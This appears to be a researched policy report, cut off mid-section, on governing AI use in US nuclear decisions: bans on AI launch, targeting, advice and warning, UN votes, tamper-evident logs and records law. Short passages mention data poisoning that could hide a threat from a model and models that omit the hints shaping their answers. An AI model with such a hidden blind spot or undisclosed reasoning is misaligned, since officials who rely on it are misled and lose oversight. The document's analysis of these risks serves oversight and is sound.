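Suppose the Taiwan crisis has worsened, and a US satellite detects the heat of rocket motors in western China. A government could ban AI at any of four points in the events that follow.

- **A warning ban** would keep AI out of processing the data from satellites and radars, so AI could not judge whether the heat came from missiles, or how many.
- **An advice ban** would stop AI from telling the president, or the officers who brief the president, whether to retaliate, wait or telephone Beijing.
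- **A targeting ban** would stop AI from choosing what American missiles would hit.
- **A launch ban** would stop AI from giving or carrying out the order to fire.

Governments find the ban on automated launch easiest to accept. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, writes in an Arms Control Association article that the danger of automating launch authority is well understood and the practice is relatively easy to prohibit. He worries more that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decisions.

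Many rules also require only a human in the loop and do not ban AI advice. An officer who reads a model's options paper for one minute and passes it on satisfies such a rule.

### What the US rules cover

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised that a person would take part in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (quoted in a news story reposted on techyes.pages.dev). "Executing" covers the launch, but "informing" matters more for advice because it can include the warning data, the intelligence summary and the options paper.

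The 2024 Framework turned this promise into an order. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that the Framework forbade agencies from using AI to remove the human from "actions critical to informing and executing" the same decisions. The order ended when NSPM-11 rescinded the Framework in June 2026.

The clause was broader than the old policy that computers may not launch nuclear weapons without human oversight, though Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* treated it as a restatement of that policy. An agency would have broken the rule if its system had sent an unchecked AI-written attack assessment straight to the president, even if the president then made every decision personally. If an officer had approved the assessment first, the agency would probably have complied. An agency could also have argued that a routine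 summary written hours earlier was not "critical".

The posture review is older than the 2024 memorandum, so NSPM-11 probably did not rescind it as "associated guidance". The principle may well survive in department policy. According to MeriTalk, department policy already reflects a ban on removing humans from decisions about nuclear use. A 2026 bill called the HALO Act would put that ban into statute.

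#### Section 1638

Congress has already put one weaker rule into statute, in section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act. In that section, whose title begins *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, Congress declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It named three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

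The provision covers only the launch, not any earlier step. The word "informing" is missing, and the section opens with praise for AI's potential to strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, reads it the same way in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, explaining that the policy allows AI in early warning and leaves the final authorisation to humans.

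Section 1638 also has little legal force. A "sense of Congress" is an opinion. The part on human action is a statement of policy, which is a little stronger, but its wording is "should not" and it gives no agency a task, a deadline or a penalty. It would therefore be hard to show that an official had violated the section. Encode calls the measure historic because there had been "zero laws" on AI in nuclear weapons systems before it, which is fair.

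A 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others would have had more effect, because auditors could have checked spending against it. It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control".

#### The 2026 proposals

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang. The draft has not become law, but the idea has support in both parties. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who introduced a similar ban in March, says in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that the committee would not have put a controversial measure into its base text.

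The word "decision" leaves some doubt about whether advice is covered. A lawyer could argue that an officer who asks a model whether to launch is using AI for the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) gives the more natural reading, that AI may not launch the weapon. Congress could settle this by adding "or to recommend".

The committee did not include a ban on using AI to select nuclear targets, although U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed one on 2 June in her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Her bill would forbid the Department of Defense from using AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or for carrying out a launch. Her office calls this an "absolute prohibition".

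But Section 4 of the bill would make it department policy that AI "may support analysis, prioritization, recommendations" and other decision support, as long as it does not replace accountable human judgment. This makes the targeting ban less absolute than it looks. If a model ranks 300 possible targets and a planner accepts the top 40, the department could call the ranking a recommendation and say the planner selected the targets.

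The bill might still regulate nuclear advice. Its definition of "high-consequence" applications mentions any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications. A model in that category would need realistic tests, logs and written approval from an official at least as senior as an under secretary. The person responsible for its use would need the practical ability to override it and, where technically feasible, enough information to understand the basis for its important outputs. That describes human control much better than "in the loop" does. However, the bill's list of mandatory categories names only nuclear targeting and launch, so the defence secretary would apparently have to decide whether to add advice.

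### What the nuclear powers have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as resolution 80/23, quotes this wording. The agreement amounts to a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, and it does not bind either country. A president who followed a model's recommendation to strike would still have kept control of the decision under the agreement.

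Britain and France made a broader promise, together with the United States, in a 2022 paper for the United Nations. The three governments said they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. He also notes that an early draft of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy included the same wording as a best practice, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

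Resolution 80/23 mentions commitments by China, the United States, Britain and France but none by Russia, which has repeatedly resisted wording on the subject.

#### The United Nations vote

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025. It demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

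That second phrase is a launch ban. The demand for human control applies more widely, because such systems also handle situational awareness, planning and decision-making (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). But the resolution does not forbid AI advice, because humans can control a system that gives it. The resolution is also not legally binding, despite the word "demands".

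No nuclear-armed state voted for the UN General Assembly resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The final vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the text on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, also with 44 abstentions.

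Mennesson and Harjani summarise the reasons. Russia thought the Assembly should not discuss the matter until the nuclear states had done so among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution covered too few of the risks and overlooked differences in how nuclear states run these systems and how much they disclose about them.

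The British and French votes look odd because both countries had already promised much the same thing. They also did not object to all scrutiny of military AI, since the United Nations lists neither as opposing or abstaining on a broader resolution on the subject, which passed by 167 votes to 5. Their stated reason suggests that they want to keep the option of using AI in supporting roles, such as advice and warning.

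#### The treaty conferences of 2026

The five-yearly review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a chance to get all five recognised nuclear powers to accept some wording on AI. The conference ended on 22 May 2026 with no agreed document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). Rauf (2026) compared the drafts in *The Bomb Wins Again* and found that the final one had already dropped all mention of AI in nuclear command, after Russia alone had opposed the wording in earlier versions.

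Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the conference's collapse mainly to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. AI was not the cause, but even if diplomats had resolved that dispute and adopted the final draft, they would have agreed on nothing about AI.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned against building AI into nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

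In the table, "human required" means that AI may do the work if a person takes part.

| Rule or statement | Launch | Targeting | Advice | Warning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 posture review | Human required | Human required if critical to the decision | Human required if critical | Human required if critical | Department policy, which an administration can change |
| 2024 Framework | Human required | Human required if critical | Human required if critical | Human required if critical | Withdrawn |
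| Section 1638 | Human required | No rule | No rule | Favours AI | In statute, as a statement of policy |
| Senate committee draft for 2027 | Bans AI | No rule | Unclear, probably no rule | No rule | Proposed |
| Gillibrand bill | Bans AI | Bans AI | Allows AI | Allows AI | Proposed |
| Biden–Xi statement | Human required | No rule | No rule | No rule | Non-binding |
| British, French and US paper of 2022 | Human required | Human required if critical | Human required if critical | Human required if critical | Non-binding |
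| UN resolution 80/23 | Human required | Human control of the system | Human control of the system | Human control of the system | Non-binding |

### What Strategic Command says about AI

US Strategic Command, the successor to SAC, runs the American nuclear forces, and its commanders have openly said they want AI for decision support. In October 2024 the commander said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage", meaning understanding a situation and acting on it faster or better than an opponent. Daryl Kimball quotes him in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

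General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM), told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". A year later, his successor said AI was "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because it helps analyse and interpret vast streams of data.

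Cotton's promise is consistent with a launch ban, but not with an advice ban if "accelerate decision-making" includes recommending what to do. The public statements do not specify whether it does, or whether a language model summarises warnings or drafts nuclear options. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he considered indirect use, through intelligence and conventional military systems, all but certain. The 2026 statement does not necessarily contradict him, since the command also analyses a great deal of data outside its nuclear command systems and formal decision procedures.

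### Should governments ban AI advice on nuclear use?

Time pressure is the most practical reason for a ban. A leader who has minutes to respond to a warning can't check a model's reasoning or have a separate team repeat the work. Models may also behave differently under a deadline, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games. Mennesson and Harjani add that fast AI output can leave less time for deliberation and diplomacy.

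A recommendation can also shape discussion among people who reject it, because people judge later information against the first figure or option they see. Psychologists call this anchoring. If the first option the president reads is a strike on six missile bases, the people in the meeting may well argue about whether six is too many and spend little time on whether to strike at all. A general's proposal has the same effect, but a general speaks for one command, while a single model could slant the papers of several agencies in the same direction.

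Nobody can test nuclear advice against experience. The only nuclear attacks in war were the two on Japan in 1945, when only the United States had the bomb. A developer can compare a model's weather forecasts with the weather, but no nuclear crisis has ended in an exchange, and there have been few nuclear crises of any kind. Mennesson and Harjani point out that scarce training data and benchmarks make accuracy hard to measure, and that a system that does well in simulations may perform poorly in real operations.

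Human advisers have never fought a nuclear war either, so this argument does not prove that models would advise worse than people, only that nobody can show they would advise better. Given the stakes, the burden of proof should fall on the people who want to add a model to the decision.

Shanahan sees clear value in military AI for warhead safety and other supporting work, but he judged the language models of 2025 "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens his objection about brittleness more than the one about opacity.

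Opponents could also corrupt the advice. Mennesson and Harjani warn that someone could tamper with a system's training data so that it ignores a particular threat, and that the change might stay hidden until a crisis. Shanahan expects adversaries to use faked audio or video of leaders, and false text tailored to distort the signs analysts watch for.

#### What a ban would cost

The main counterargument is that AI could make warning more reliable. Shanahan lists better early warning and more consistent tracking of an opponent's forces among AI's possible stabilising effects. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers had to notice that their screens did not match the sensors. Software could make that comparison continuously, and might recognise sunlight reflecting off clouds as a false alarm. Leaders have little time to decide, and more reliable warning would give them more.

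This is a strong argument against a warning ban, but it barely applies to an advice ban, because a system can report that no radar confirms the satellite's signal without recommending a response. Better tracking also has a drawback. Shanahan fears that if AI could reliably find submarines and mobile missile launchers, their owners would doubt that these forces could survive an attack, and either side might feel more pressure to strike first.

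Critics of a ban have a better point when they ask where processing ends and advice begins. In the Taiwan example, a system might produce these statements one after another:

1. A satellite has detected twelve sources of heat.
2. They are probably missiles, and they are heading towards Guam.
3. The pattern is consistent with a limited attack on US bases.
4. The president could retaliate against the launch sites, retaliate more widely or wait.
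5. Retaliation against the launch sites is the best option.

Only the last statement recommends anything, but the third may determine the president's response, because a president who has read "limited attack" is already thinking about a limited reply. A ban on explicit recommendations alone would leave most of the model's influence in place.

A government could reasonably draw the line after the second statement. AI would be allowed to report physical facts that another sensor can confirm, such as the number, position and speed of objects, but not to interpret an opponent's intentions or to list or rank responses. Some cases would be unclear, but officers could apply the rule without studying the software.

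A rule that covered only nuclear command systems would miss AI advice that comes from outside them. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, according to Shanahan, and many ordinary networks feed information to them. An analyst might have used a chatbot the day before a decision to write the report that convinced everyone China was about to attack. Shanahan therefore wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

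Disclosure and a ban on AI advice would work well together. The ban would apply to the last stage, when there is no time to check anything, and disclosure would apply to the earlier work, where so many analysts already use these tools that a ban would be impractical. This combination would keep most of what AI's supporters promise, since their best examples concern warning, which the ban would not cover.

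### Could anyone verify a ban?

Other states could not verify a ban on AI advice with any confidence today. Arms control inspectors have usually counted large objects such as missiles and bombers. A language model is a file that staff can copy to another computer in minutes, and the advice it gives looks like any other text. Even if an inspector found no model at a command post, staff could install one later that day or use one at another office to draft a briefing.

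Inspections would also be dangerous for the state that allowed them. To prove that no AI influenced a decision, it would have to reveal how warnings travel, who receives them and what software they pass through, which is what an enemy would need to know to disrupt its command. Mennesson and Harjani note that nuclear states have consistently been reluctant to disclose details of these systems. Even inspections of the weapons themselves have ended between the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, and Rauf points out that no data exchanges or on-site inspections remain.

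Compliance with a launch ban is somewhat easier to demonstrate. A state could show visitors that two officers must turn keys or enter codes before a missile can fire. The visitors would still have to trust that there was no other way to launch, and they would not learn from the demonstration why officers might be ordered to fire.

Verification is much more feasible within a single country, because a government can give its own inspectors security clearances. The inspectors could list the software on nuclear command networks, watch exercises and trace the sources of each briefing paper afterwards. The logs in Gillibrand's bill would help. Inspectors would find it hardest to detect an officer who had privately asked a model for advice and written up the answer by hand.

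The lack of foreign inspection matters less for a ban on AI advice than for a limit on missiles, where a country that destroys its missiles becomes weaker if its rival secretly keeps its own. Refusing AI advice in its own nuclear decisions protects a country from a model's mistakes whether or not its rival does the same. The country would lose by acting alone only if the advice were good enough to give the rival an advantage, which nobody has shown.

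Public commitments can therefore be useful even if nobody can check them. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a rival is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising. A detailed published policy, of the kind resolution 80/23 requests, would give other governments specific claims to compare with what their intelligence services observe, though it would not eliminate that fear. It would also give the state's own officers a rule to cite when a superior asks for the model's advice.

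## How can a government record what an AI contributed to a decision?

Governments can keep a log of prompts and answers, pass records laws that require officials to preserve it, and put a provenance label on the finished document. A log can prove what staff asked a model and what it answered, and records laws determine whether the log still exists when someone investigates. Only the label helps readers before the decision is made. US intelligence agencies have rules on citations and labels, but no published rule appears to require every national security agency to keep a full log. Guidance from August 2026 may let staff delete a model's draft as soon as the finished document exists.

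### Reconstructing one sentence

Suppose a model drafted this sentence in the president's briefing on Taiwan: "The brigade has asked for fuel by Thursday, which indicates preparation for a landing." After the crisis, an inspector general asks why the sentence didn't mention the brigade's similar request before the spring exercise. A useful log entry would look something like this.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
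|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, version 3.1 | Which system to test again |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2; a standing instruction to write at most two sentences | Whether the agency's own instructions shaped the answer |
| Prompt | "Summarise today's reporting on the brigade for a senior reader" | Whether the wording steered the model |
| Sources retrieved | Twelve reports, one of them on the spring exercise | What material the model had |
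| Answer | "The brigade has asked for fuel by Thursday, which may indicate preparation for a landing. It made a similar request before an exercise in the spring." | The model's exact words |
| Human edits | At 04:12 the analyst changed "may indicate" to "indicates" and cut the second sentence | What people changed |
| Approver | The branch chief, at 04:20 | Who accepted the final wording |
| Recipients | The president's briefer and two officials | Who may have relied on it |

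In this case the log shows that the model found the exercise and mentioned it, and that the analyst removed the mention. If the report on the exercise had been missing from the retrieved sources, the search would have been at fault. If the model had retrieved the report but not mentioned it, the summary would have been at fault. The president would have read the same sentence in all three cases, but each fault needs a different repair.

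The log has to store the answer itself because running the prompt again may not reproduce it, as tests by Jensen and colleagues showed. Pangea Research, which writes about intelligence standards, points out that the model version, the phrasing of the prompt and any system-level instructions all change what a generative model produces. The agency should also keep a working copy of the model so it can test whether a fault recurs. This is easier with a model installed on a government network than with one that a company updates and retires on its own schedule.

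### Linking the entries

Someone who fears blame may want to change the log afterwards. The usual technical defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a text. SHA-256, a common method, always gives a 64-character code. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same code.

The system links the entries by including each entry's hash in the next entry before it calculates the next hash:

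hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

With invented codes, shortened to four characters, the Taiwan log might run as follows:

1. Entry 41 holds the model's answer. Its hash is 7c1e.
2. Entry 42 holds the analyst's edit and the code 7c1e. Its hash is b903.
3. Entry 43 holds the branch chief's approval and the code b903. Its hash is 2fd8.

Suppose the analyst later deletes the spring exercise from entry 41, so that the model appears to have missed it. The hash of entry 41 becomes e4a6, but entry 42 still contains the original hash, 7c1e. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

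An administrator who controlled the whole log could hide a change by recalculating every later hash. To prevent this, the agency can send its newest hash every hour to someone it does not control, such as an inspector general. The hash does not reveal the secret text. If the inspector general holds 2fd8 for entry 43 and the log now has a different hash for that entry, someone has rewritten the log.

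A chain can't reveal a conversation that nobody logged, and it preserves entries that were false when they were made. No published US intelligence rule appears to require such a chain. ICD 505, ODNI's 2025 directive on AI, requires agencies to keep data traceable between a model's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves the choice of method to them.

### What records law preserves

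The Federal Records Act governs which documents US agencies must keep. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how the Act applies to AI. The memo is dated 21 August 2026, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Whether AI material is a federal record depends on what happened to it afterwards, such as whether officials relied on it in a decision, circulated it or saved it in an agency system. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a record.

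The finished Taiwan briefing is clearly a record by this test. The model's answer probably is too, since the analyst saved it and used it for official business. But the guidance also has a category of "intermediary" records, which staff use to create a later record and may destroy once that record exists. A model's draft seems to fit this category, so an agency could apparently keep the briefing's sentence about fuel and lawfully delete the model's answer, which mentioned the spring exercise.

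Answers that an agency never acts on have even less protection, because according to the National Archives, such query results are probably not records at all. If a model had suggested asking Beijing what the brigade was doing, and a planner had left that out of the options paper, nobody would have to keep the suggestion, even though it would be the best evidence that staff had a peaceful option and dropped it.

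Under the guidance, an audit trail (a log of a user's queries and results) likewise becomes a record if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation, but not merely because it sits in the AI system. This rule is little help after a crisis, because the trail may be gone before anyone decides to investigate. Some products also let users turn off the audit trail.

Most of the queries that federal employees type have no lasting value, so it is sensible not to keep them all. But agencies may keep more than the minimum. In its guidance, the U.S. Army (2025) tells the owners of AI systems to capture and manage the records those systems generate, including prompts and AI-generated content. King County, in Washington state, treats prompts and results as public records whenever they concern county business. A county clerk who uses a chatbot for routine work may therefore have a stricter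 duty to keep records than a federal planner who uses one to draft options for a blockade.

The National Archives mostly lets each agency decide what counts as a record. An agency could therefore rule, before a crisis, that the AI material behind any briefing for senior leaders has value as evidence and must be kept for a set period, such as ten years.

In March 2025 *New Scientist* used British freedom of information law to obtain and publish the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. The records show what he asked and what the model answered, but not whether he took its advice. The law exempts much national security material from disclosure, so a similar exchange about Taiwan would probably stay secret.

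#### The president's own questions

If the president or White House staff consult a model, the relevant law is the Presidential Records Act of 1978, because the Federal Records Act has never applied to presidential records. As the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) explains, the 1978 act makes the records of official business public property and requires presidents to ensure that their deliberations and decisions are "adequately documented". A president controls the records while in office but may destroy them only in narrow circumstances. The public can't see them until at least five years after the president leaves office, and the president can extend that to 12 years for some categories.

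Congress passed the law after Richard Nixon made an agreement that let him take his Oval Office tapes and allowed their eventual destruction. The law covers records in any format, so it would probably apply to a president's exchange with a model about whether to escalate. It does not specify how much of the exchange counts as adequate documentation.

The current administration disputes that the law binds it. On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the act unconstitutional, arguing that Congress has no power to regulate presidential papers, which presidents owned until the 1970s. The Congressional Research Service raises two counterarguments. The Supreme Court upheld a similar law about Nixon's papers in 1977, and a clause of the Constitution that the opinion did not address lets Congress make rules for government property.

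On 20 May, Judge John D. Bates ruled that the White House must keep following the Presidential Records Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). The administration appealed, and Hallas (2026) reports in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* that the appeals court sharply questioned its argument in October. The case could go on to the Supreme Court, according to Johnson (2026) in *Do Americans own the president's papers?* The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December. If the administration wins, no law would require a president to keep a conversation in which a model encouraged the president's own assumptions.

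### Citations and labels in intelligence reports

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, already requires intelligence analysts to identify their sources and methods, separate information from judgment and assess plausible alternative explanations. It doesn't mention AI, but an analyst who cut the spring exercise from the Taiwan summary would probably have breached it, whether or not a model was involved, because the exercise was the main evidence for an innocent explanation.

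ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, adds numbered endnotes. Each judgment that depends on a source needs a note that lets the reader find that source, and the note should cite the most original usable one. If a note cited only the model's summary of an intercept, an official could see that nobody had gone back to the intercept.

ICD 206 also requires agencies to keep a record of short-lived sources, such as a phone call or a "chat session transcript", for at least one year. ODNI wrote this in 2015, presumably with conversations between people in mind. If an agency treated an exchange with a model as a source, the rule could require the agency to keep the model's answer, which the National Archives guidance might let it destroy.

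However, readers are most likely to go without endnotes during a crisis. If urgency makes full sourcing impossible, the agency may circulate the report without it and reissue a complete version up to 30 days later. The Taiwan briefing concerns something that may happen on Thursday, so the complete version could arrive after the event.

In December 2024 ODNI issued a more specific standard, ICS 206-01, on citing public and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, it covers AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems. Under the checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, analysts should record the tool's name, version and relevant parameters, the origin of its training data and measures of its performance. These details would fill several fields of the Taiwan log. But the standard concerns open and commercial sources, so it may not apply when a model summarises a secret intercept.

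ICD 505 requires a notice of AI involvement, which covers secret sources too, and suggests a watermark as one way to give it. But most of the directive, including this requirement, does not apply when an analyst uses a free public chatbot in its ordinary form and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who used one to draft background on Chinese fuel logistics could apparently omit the notice.

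A public list of ODNI directives marks some as withdrawn, but not ICD 505 or ICS 206-01. This is weak evidence that both remain in force even though the 2024 memorandum was withdrawn.

#### A label in use

By June 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, had adopted a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* reports that the label goes on every such product. The agency's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the label shows readers that the product "has not been touched by human hands", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. He thought it important for military commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this.

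This is the clearest public evidence that an American agency labels AI work for senior readers, though it comes from the agency's own director, not an audit. Like the 2024 Framework's warning, the label does not cover mixed human and AI work, such as the Taiwan sentence. But readers may need a warning more for such work, because it looks like ordinary human analysis.

#### Rules that leave the answer out

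The US notice *Responsible Use of Classified National Security Information and Controlled Unclassified Information with Artificial Intelligence* (Information Security Oversight Office [ISOO], 2026) covers which AI systems may receive classified information, but sets no rule for labelling or logging their output.

That is a missed opportunity, because the same office sets standards for marking classified documents, which already carry a classification mark on each paragraph. A second mark for AI-drafted text could use the same system, and officials are already trained to copy a paragraph's marks along with its text.

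Section 6602 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the head of each intelligence agency to "track and evaluate performance" of its AI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602*, 2025). An agency can do this with average scores, without keeping the AI's answers that informed a particular briefing. Tech Policy Press calls the act's framework "threadbare" compared with the 2024 guidance, which seems fair with respect to record-keeping.

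The White House's NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as including the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes. It doesn't mention logs or labels, but an agency could hardly monitor a system without some record of what it produced. The governance policy, still missing in December 2026, could reasonably turn the requirement into a logging rule. The Senate's draft defence act for 2027 would require records of how systems select targets, but that would not cover a briefing.

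### Do labels change what readers believe?

Experiments suggest that a plain "AI-generated" label lowers trust without identifying which claims to doubt. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label made readers rate a headline as less accurate whether it was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. This effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Many readers assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely by itself.

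*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and others saw no label. Most believed the label they saw, but the argument changed participants' views by about the same amount in every group.

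The two results are compatible because a reader can trust a text less and still absorb its argument. Neither experiment involved officials, secret reports or a deadline. Officials who see the same label on most of their papers may stop noticing it, but nobody appears to have tested this in a crisis exercise.

A more specific label would probably help more. An official who reads "AI summarised twelve reports; an analyst checked the summary against two of them" knows how much checking remains. The label must also stay with the text when someone copies it. If a White House aide types the fuel sentence into a one-page note for the president, a watermark on the original document won't carry over. A log can help if it numbers each passage and people copy the number with the text, but someone who paraphrases the sentence will probably drop the number.

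### What a log leaves out

A complete log would show that the president received the sentence about fuel, but not whether it persuaded the president, since a general's phone call may have mattered more. Asking people afterwards is unreliable because they may not mention the AI's influence, as in the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues. Staff could get better evidence by asking each official to write down a preferred option before reading the AI-assisted paper. If an official then changed their mind, the inspector general would know when it happened, but not whether the paper caused it.

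A model's own account of its reasons can be unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When the hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, and their rates may differ. Still, a log should record a model's explanation as an output, not as the cause of its answer. To test more directly whether a source affected the answer, an investigator can remove it, run the same model several times and see whether the answers change.

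Officials may also avoid being recorded. They can ask a question on a private phone, have a colleague ask it, or switch off the audit trail if the product allows it. The log would then cover routine work better than the most important conversations.

Recording can do harm even when officials comply. A minister who has seen Kyle's questions in the press may hesitate to ask a model what a blockade is in international law, and a leader who is afraid to look ignorant is more dangerous in a crisis than one who asks. One compromise, based on the Presidential Records Act, is to preserve everything but delay public access for years. Inspectors with security clearances could still read the log after an error such as the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo. Some officials would doubt, with reason, that the log would stay sealed, because a foreign intelligence service would badly want to read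 it. The questions a president asks during a blockade reveal what the president fears and which options are still open.

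## Does consulting several models give independent advice?

Several models give advice that is only partly independent. A second model will often expose an error that only the first made, such as an invented port of departure. But models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The US government buys models from several companies, but no government appears to have published a rule requiring officials to put the same question to more than one.

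### What a rule would require

The clearest proposal for compulsory model diversity comes from the blogger prue, who calls it "ensemble governance". Officials would base critical decisions on the combined output of several different models, and the strictest diversity standards would apply to national security, the courts and essential infrastructure. The proposal does not set out a procedure, but a workable rule would need at least three parts:

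- Staff would consult models from different developers. Two products that run on the same underlying model would count as one.
- Staff would prompt each model separately and give it the original reports, not another model's summary. A second officer would also word the question independently, because three models that someone asks "Why are they about to land?" may all accept that a landing is coming.
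- Staff would report any disagreement to the decision-maker. Suppose three models put the chance of a Chinese landing at 80%, 75% and 20%. The average, 58%, matches none of them and hides the reason for the low figure, which may be the spring exercise.

If staff changed the model and the wording at the same time, they could not tell which had caused a difference in the answers. They would need to run both wordings through all three models and compare the six answers. They would also have to report all six, or a planner could pass on only the answer that supported the preferred option.

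### What agreement among three models proves

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the brigade is preparing to land, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Exactly two are wrong 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6% of the time. A majority vote is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single model.

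Now suppose that half of each model's errors have a shared cause, such as a bad translation that all three read. The shared cause misleads all three models 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, each model errs independently 11.1% of the time, which keeps its total error at 20%. The vote fails in 3.4% of those cases, or 3.1% of all cases. Adding the 10% brings the vote's total error rate to 13.1%.

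| | Independent errors | Half of each model's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| All three are wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |
| When one model is wrong, at least one other contradicts it | 96% | 49% |

Shared errors make the vote only slightly less accurate, but they make unanimity much weaker evidence that the answer is right. A president who hears that all three models agree might think the chance of error has fallen from 20% to 1.5%, when it is 13.8%. The other two models also catch only about half of the first one's errors, whereas they would catch nearly all of them if the models' errors were independent.

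Researchers often measure shared error as a correlation, which is 0 if models' errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula to convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent models:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

The shared-cause example has a correlation of 0.44, so its three models are worth about 1.6 independent ones. Adding more models barely helps, because at that correlation even a hundred would be worth only 2.2. The formula measures how much independent information the answers contain but does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

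### How often models make the same mistakes

Engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without consulting each other. The program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

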